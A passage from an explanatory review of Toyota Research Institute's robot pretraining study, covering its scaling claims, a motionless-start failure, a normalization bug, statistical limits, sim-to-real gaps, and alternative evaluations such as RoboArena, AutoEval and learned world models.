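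When finetuning used 15% of the demonstrations, the test distinguished all four LBMs and the baseline from one another, and task completion rose with every increase in pretraining. The trend was the same with 50% and 100%, and the best result came from using all the pretraining data and all the demonstrations. Adding the outside recordings, most of them from different robots, made a difference the test could detect when finetuning used 0%, 15% or 50% of the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues also found that these recordings improve performance on unseen tasks and under distribution shift.

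Barreiros and colleagues see a trade-off between the number of task demonstrations and the size of the pretraining mixture. A larger mixture, even one full of recordings from unrelated robots, helps more when a team has few demonstrations of its task. With many demonstrations, a smaller mixture may do about as well. For the kitchen tasks, that point lies somewhere between 196 and 392 demonstrations, since the extra benefit of the outside recordings was no longer distinguishable at the full 392.

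The preprint presents this experiment under the heading of scaling laws. In the abstract of the journal version, Barreiros and colleagues still write that performance "predictably increased" with the scale and diversity of pretraining, and the project page says that AI scaling "appears alive and well in robotics". In research on language models, a scaling law is an equation that forecasts how well a larger training run will do, fitted to runs that span several orders of magnitude. The TRI team did not fit such an equation or forecast any results. If the tasks are of average length, the smallest of the team's four pretraining mixtures has about 136 hours of data, and the largest has about 12 times as much.

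The largest step, from 545 to about 1,695 hours, changes the kind of data as well as the amount. Within TRI's own data, the number of tasks and the number of hours grow together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There appears to be only one pretraining run per mixture, and repeated runs on the same data can give somewhat different policies. The team reports no sudden jumps in performance, but with four mixtures only a very large jump would be visible. The experiment shows that more pretraining data helped on these tasks and was still helping at 1,700 hours, but not how much another 10,000 hours would add.

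Other groups are also relying on pooled data. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), which uses more than 20,000 hours of video of people, describes the transfer of skills from people to robot hands as "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon". Boston Dynamics combines Ramen data with recordings from Atlas and from a test stand with only the robot's upper body. Its account includes no comparison with a policy trained without the Ramen data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

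### The robot that did not move

The main exception is a simulated task called TurnCupUpsideDown, with 490 demonstrations. Under nominal conditions, the finetuned LBM succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts and the baseline in 68.5%. In 89 of the finetuned LBM's 200 rollouts, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out. It succeeded in 67 of the other 111, or 60%, which is not distinguishable from the baseline's rate. The finetuned LBM's lower overall success rate therefore came mainly from rollouts in which the robot never started.

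The cause is that some demonstrations begin with the robot standing still, because the operator was slow to start or the recording began before the steering software had loaded. A policy trained to copy these recordings learns to sometimes do nothing when the scene is untouched. If the robot stays still, the next images look the same, and because the policy receives only two successive moments, nothing in its input shows that the robot has already waited ten seconds.

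TRI tried cutting the start of each demonstration, up to the point where the gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees. This removed 11.7% of the simulated data in Ramen and 3.3% of the real data. Baselines trained on the filtered data did better in simulation. LBMs pretrained on it started moving much sooner, but without finetuning they carried out the wrong task more often. After filtering, the baseline beat the pretrained LBM on six of the 16 seen tasks, up from three.

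Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the network had been learning to use the language instruction from the motionless frames. These frames come from the start of a recording, when scenes for different tasks look alike and only the instruction distinguishes them. Once the robot is reaching for a kiwi, the images alone show what it should do next. Removing the early frames therefore removes many of the examples in which the instruction matters most.

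As a compromise, the team pretrained on unfiltered data for the main results, then used filtered data for finetuning and for the baseline on simulated tasks. It did not filter the data for real tasks, where it saw no trouble with the robot starting. The finetuned LBM thus failed on the cup task because of a behavior learned in pretraining that 10,000 steps of finetuning on filtered data did not remove. When the team instead finetuned an LBM pretrained on filtered data, overall performance was about the same, but performance on the tasks with the worst delays improved considerably.

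This delay also affects the robustness result. On the cup task and two others the team examined, the kiwi and banana tasks, the LBMs started moving much sooner under distribution shift than under nominal conditions, perhaps because the altered scenes looked less like the motionless frames. Part of the finetuned LBM's larger lead under distribution shift may therefore come from starting sooner rather than better handling of new lighting and textures. TRI compared filtered and unfiltered pretraining only under nominal conditions, so the size of the effect is unknown. Anyone running a similar trial can check for the problem by plotting when the robot first moves in each rollout, as TRI did.

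## Where such a comparison can mislead, and other ways to evaluate robots

TRI's statistics describe the networks it tested, on its own tasks, robots and simulator. Most of the study's weaknesses lie in generalizing from those networks to pretraining as a whole.

### One training run per policy

Training involves chance. The program shuffles the demonstrations, draws random noise, and starts the baseline's transformer from random weights. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, which may have different success rates. Barreiros and colleagues write the success rate that a dataset leads to as an average over all of these networks:

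$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{dataset}) = \int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success} \mid w)\; p_{\text{train}}(w \mid \text{dataset})\, dw$$

Here $w$ is one possible set of weights, $p_{\text{eval}}$ is how often a robot with those weights succeeds, and $p_{\text{train}}$ is how likely training is to produce them. To estimate the integral, a team would train many networks on the same data, measure each one's success rate and take the average. TRI's intervals cover only the uncertainty in measuring a single trained network's success rate, not how much that rate might vary between training runs.

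Suppose retraining shifts a policy's true success rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 200 rollouts per policy and success rates near 50%, sampling error alone gives the difference between two policies a standard error of 5 points. Including the variation from retraining raises it to 8.7 points. If two training methods were equally good on average, a test designed for 5% false positives would then show a significant difference between them about 26% of the time. Often one trained network really would be better than the other, but because of chance in training rather than a better method.

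Running more rollouts on the same two networks doesn't fix this. Spreading the 200 rollouts over four training runs per method would cut the standard error to 6.1 points, but would require four times as much training. Barreiros and colleagues considered it too expensive to repeat training enough times for statistically significant results.

The study's design gives some protection against luck in training. Each task has its own finetuned LBM and its own baseline, so lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel when results are pooled. Luck in pretraining doesn't cancel, because the finetuned LBMs in the main comparisons all start from the same pretrained one. A separate LBM, pretrained without the motionless frames, did about as well overall after finetuning, which is somewhat reassuring.

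### Many tasks in one figure

TRI's correction for multiple comparisons covers the three policies within each task, but not across all the tasks in a figure. If the three policies were equally good on all 16 seen simulated tasks, the chance of at least one false difference in the figure could be as high as 56%. For only the comparisons between the finetuned LBM and the baseline, it would be about 24%. Barreiros and colleagues decided that adjusting for every task would make the individual tests too strict. A Bonferroni correction over all 48 tests would raise the smallest gap that 200 rollouts can usually detect from about 16 points to 21.

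The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single result. Chance might explain the baseline's win at stacking plates, for example, but it can't explain the finetuned LBM's 10 wins under distribution shift.

The pooled comparisons avoid the problem by testing the rollouts from all tasks together. But they show only which policy did better on the tasks tested. A broader claim depends on how the team chose those tasks. TRI drew the 16 seen simulated tasks at random from its simulated collection, but designed the five long real tasks for the study.

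### A mistake in the training data

Before training, TRI's software rescales most of the numbers that describe a motion, so that large and small movements fall in a similar range. For a value $x$, it computes

$$y = \min\left(\max\left(-1.5,\; 2\,\frac{x - x^{0.02}}{x^{0.98} - x^{0.02}} - 1\right),\; 1.5\right)$$

where $x^{0.02}$ and $x^{0.98}$ are the 2nd and 98th percentiles of that number in the data source. On the robot, the software reverses the calculation to get a real movement.

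Because of a coding error, the program rescaled some pretraining examples with the percentiles of a different data source. Suppose the percentiles for TRI's robots are −10 and 10 cm, so that a 5 cm movement becomes 0.5. With another source's percentiles of −20 and 20 cm, the same movement would become 0.25. A network that learned to output 0.25 would then move the robot only 2.5 cm, because its output would be converted back to centimeters with the percentiles for TRI's robots.

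TRI found the error after finishing the trials, and real trials were too expensive to repeat. Instead, TRI pretrained a corrected LBM and tested it, without finetuning, on the 16 seen simulated tasks. The correction made little difference under nominal conditions, but under distribution shift the corrected LBM did better on four tasks and in the pooled results. The Dryad data for the 2026 journal version include this as an added comparison, so the main results still come from the LBM with the error.

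The mistake probably made pretraining look less useful than it is, because it affected the LBM but not the baseline. Its effect on the finetuned LBM is unknown, since TRI reports no finetuned version of the corrected network. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, because the correction required a new training run. Barreiros and colleagues conclude that choices such as normalization often matter more than changes to the architecture or algorithm, and that researchers should isolate such choices when comparing methods.

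### When the simulator and the robot disagree

TRI tested versions of the kiwi and mug tasks both in simulation and on real robots. In the last column, a real rollout counts as a success only if the robot finished within the simulator's time limit.

| Task and policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task baseline | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
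| Kiwi, pretrained LBM | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, finetuned LBM | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task baseline | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained LBM | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, finetuned LBM | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

Much of the disagreement between real and simulated scores comes from the simulator's fixed time limit. The extra time on real robots helped the LBMs in particular, because they sometimes did the wrong task first and then the right one. With equal time limits, the real and simulated mug scores are within 9 points of each other for the baseline and the finetuned LBM. For the pretrained LBM, the correction overshoots, leaving the real score 20 points below the simulated one.

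The time limit doesn't explain the gap between the finetuned LBM's 70% and 9% on the kiwi task. In simulation, this policy often failed to start moving, a problem that TRI traced to motionless frames in the demonstrations. On the real robot, it had almost no visible pauses. Barreiros and colleagues think the likely reason is that the real data had a smaller share of motionless frames, but they had not fully explained the discrepancy.

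Results in simulation can differ greatly from results on real robots. On the kiwi task, the finetuned LBM led the baseline by 38 points on real robots but trailed it by 4.5 points in simulation, where the gap was well within sampling error. The evidence on visual robustness and the size of the pretraining mixture, and most of the evidence on how much data pretraining saves, comes from the same simulator, so it deserves less confidence than the number of rollouts suggests.

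Success rates also depend on the time limit for each rollout. When the simulator's time limit is applied to the real-world kiwi task, the finetuned LBM's lead grows from 38 to 50 percentage points. Teams can show this effect by recording when each rollout succeeded and reporting success rates for several time limits.

### One laboratory, one robot and one main design

All of the study's trials on real robots used the same type of two-armed station at one organization. The main results also come from one architecture, although the journal version tests two others in simulation. One keeps the transformer but trains it by flow matching, in which the network learns the direction and speed that carry random noise toward a motion, instead of estimating the noise to remove. The other keeps diffusion but replaces the transformer with a U-Net.

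TRI repeated the comparison on the eight unseen simulated tasks with each alternative, under nominal conditions and distribution shift. The Dryad files list the outcome of every rollout and the statistical letters, so readers can check task by task whether the finetuned LBM's lead depends on the network or the training objective. These networks need their own pretraining, so the comparison also partly checks whether the lead came from a lucky pretraining run. But it uses the same simulator and demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold in another laboratory.

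Lin and colleagues found that robot pretraining benefited a larger vision-language model trained by flow matching. This is stronger evidence that the benefit isn't specific to the original network, though it comes from the same organization.

Boston Dynamics says it uses a diffusion transformer with flow matching to control all of Atlas at 30 steps a second, so a similar design can work on a very different robot. An independent group could start from Hugging Face's *Multitask DiT Policy*, an open implementation based on TRI's design that can be trained with either diffusion or flow matching.

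### Are robotics papers measuring noise?

Barreiros and colleagues warn of a "significant risk" that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise. They base this warning on sample sizes and do not count how many published results would fail a proper test.

A simple calculation supports the concern. If two policies each succeed half the time and a team runs 20 rollouts of each, their measured rates will differ by 20 points or more about 27% of the time. If one policy is 10 points better (60% against 50%), the worse one will score higher in about one comparison in five. Selective publication would make this worse. With 50 rollouts per policy, a difference must reach about 20 points to be significant, so any significant result will overstate a true 10-point improvement by a factor of about two.

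*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy as typical. That is fewer than three rollouts per task. Even with all the tasks pooled, an evaluation this small can usually detect only gaps of about 28 points or more.

About a dozen rollouts per policy are enough to detect an improvement in success rate from 30% to 80%, so a small trial can be convincing when a method makes a nearly impossible task routine. Small trials are mainly a problem when papers claim modest improvements without reporting uncertainty.

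Other researchers agree that standard practice is unreliable but differ on why. Snyder and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TRI's, focus on the number of rollouts and the statistical test. Atreya and colleagues, whose work TRI partly funded, argue that conventional evaluations cover too few tasks and places to rank general-purpose policies reliably. If they are right, a laboratory could run thousands of rollouts in one room and get a precise but unrepresentative result.

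Han and Choi (2026), in *ROEP*, object to relying on success rate alone. A policy may fail because the software feeding it images or carrying out its motions doesn't match the setup it was trained for. In their protocol, they first check this connection and confirm that the policy works under normal conditions. They interpret a drop in success under altered images only after these checks, and they compare the drop with the variation between repeated runs.

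Han and Choi applied the protocol to three models on eight simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts for each combination under normal conditions. One model, VLA-Adapter, did well on one group of tasks but succeeded much less often on the other when the images were altered, mostly because it ran out of time. TRI might have caught its normalization error with a similar check on its training data, by converting a sample of rescaled motions back to centimeters with the correct percentiles for each source and comparing them with the original recordings.

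### Comparisons spread over many laboratories

RoboArena does not use the fixed tasks and repeated starting scenes that TRI carefully controlled. An evaluator at any participating laboratory requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, both of which can change completely between comparisons, then runs the policies one after the other from closely matched initial conditions. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

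The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability score $\theta$ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The model ignores differences between tasks, so Atreya and colleagues extended it:

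$$p(A > B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over $T$ hidden types of task. Each type has a frequency $\nu_t$ and a difficulty $\tau_t$, and $\psi$ represents a policy's particular strength or weakness on that type. The product is large when A is likely to succeed and B to fail. A task so easy that both succeed, or so hard that both fail, gives little evidence about which is better. TRI aimed for 50% success rates for the same reason. The fitting program estimates all of these quantities from the evaluators' choices alone.

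Atreya and colleagues tested seven policies at seven universities in 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The average progress scores across all rollouts gave a reference ranking. RoboArena's rankings matched it better than the conventional 17-task evaluation did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

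This test favors RoboArena because the reference ranking comes from the same evaluators, scenes and tasks as the comparisons. The conventional evaluation had to predict results on tasks it did not include. The experiment shows that a modest number of comparisons can predict the result of a much larger set from the same network of laboratories. A fairer test would use a reference ranking from new laboratories.

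RoboArena's main advantage over TRI's laboratory is its variety of rooms, objects and instructions, chosen by people who don't share one idea of what a good task is. It also spreads the work, because evaluators earn a credit toward a comparison involving their own policy for each comparison they run. Policies run on their owners' servers, so companies can take part without releasing their weights.

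But RoboArena could not have been used for TRI's main comparison, because every policy must be able to attempt whatever task the evaluator invents, and a single-task baseline can't. RoboArena could compare two general-purpose policies pretrained on different data. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and that they haven't tested it against evaluators who deliberately cheat. The prototype also covers only one type of robot, which has a single arm.

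### Robots that reset and score themselves

AutoEval, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures a policy's success rate on a physical robot without people having to set up and watch every rollout. Researchers submit a policy to a queue. The system runs it, decides whether it succeeded, and resets the scene for the next attempt.

This could solve the sample-size problem. If an attempt and its reset took two minutes in total, one robot could finish the 770 rollouts needed to distinguish success rates of 50% and 60% in about 26 hours. With TRI's method, operators would have to rebuild the scene by hand 770 times.

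The work shifts to preparing each task, because someone has to build a reliable reset and a reliable success detector. That is practical for opening a drawer, but very difficult for cutting an apple or cleaning a litter box. Even TRI's human operators had trouble resetting scenes with food, loose particles or many objects.

Automatic scoring adds another source of error. If the detector is wrong in 5% of rollouts for both policies, a true 10-point gap shrinks to 9, and more rollouts can make up for that. But if the detector makes more mistakes with one policy's way of doing the task, it can create a false difference that looks more certain as data is added. People should therefore recheck a sample of the results for every policy, as TRI did with its operators' scores.

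### Matched simulators and learned world models

Simulation takes even fewer resources, but its results are useful only if they predict what happens on a real robot. SIMPLER, a 2024 framework by Li, Hsu and colleagues, tried to make simulated tests match real ones. According to Barreiros and colleagues, it reduces differences in control by measuring how the physical system behaves, and differences in appearance by editing and matching images. TRI did not try to make its own simulator match the real world exactly.

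A simulator can be judged by its mean maximum rank violation, a measure that Li and colleagues used and RoboArena adopted. For each policy, the measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0. TRI's simulator scores about 0.25 on the kiwi task and 0.31 on the mug task, using the full real-world success rates. These figures are rough, because each covers only three policies, some of the simulated differences are within sampling error, and TRI trained separate specialists for the simulator and the real robots. Still, they are a reason to check the ranking on each task before replacing real trials with simulated ones.

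A simulator can recreate a scene exactly, change only the lighting, and run thousands of rollouts overnight. Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, an open framework from November 2026, automatically generates tasks and demonstrations in a simulated tabletop world. That makes it well suited to studying how training data affect a policy, though results with toy blocks may not carry over to a kitchen.

Simulated tests now also cover very different kinds of controllers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practices five times on each of ten tasks, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task. Ten scenes are too few to compare models reliably on any one task, and even all 100 leave an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points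 either way if each scene is scored as a success or failure.

A learned world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a network trained on video and robot recordings. The evaluator gives it a starting image, and the policy outputs a motion. The world model predicts the camera images that would follow, the policy uses them to choose its next motion, and the process repeats. A person or another model then judges the outcome. This could let evaluators test a policy without a robot, in a room that has been photographed but not modeled in 3D.

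Each prediction a world model makes depends on the ones before it. A policy like TRI's plans a new motion every 0.8 seconds, so the three-minute apple task would take about 225 rounds of prediction, and a small error in the position of the knife could ruin the rest of the rollout. A world model might also show a weak grasp holding when the object would really slip, especially if its training data contain few failures. Such errors could favor one policy over another, so a world model needs the same check as any other simulator, which is to test several policies on enough real rollouts to establish which is better.
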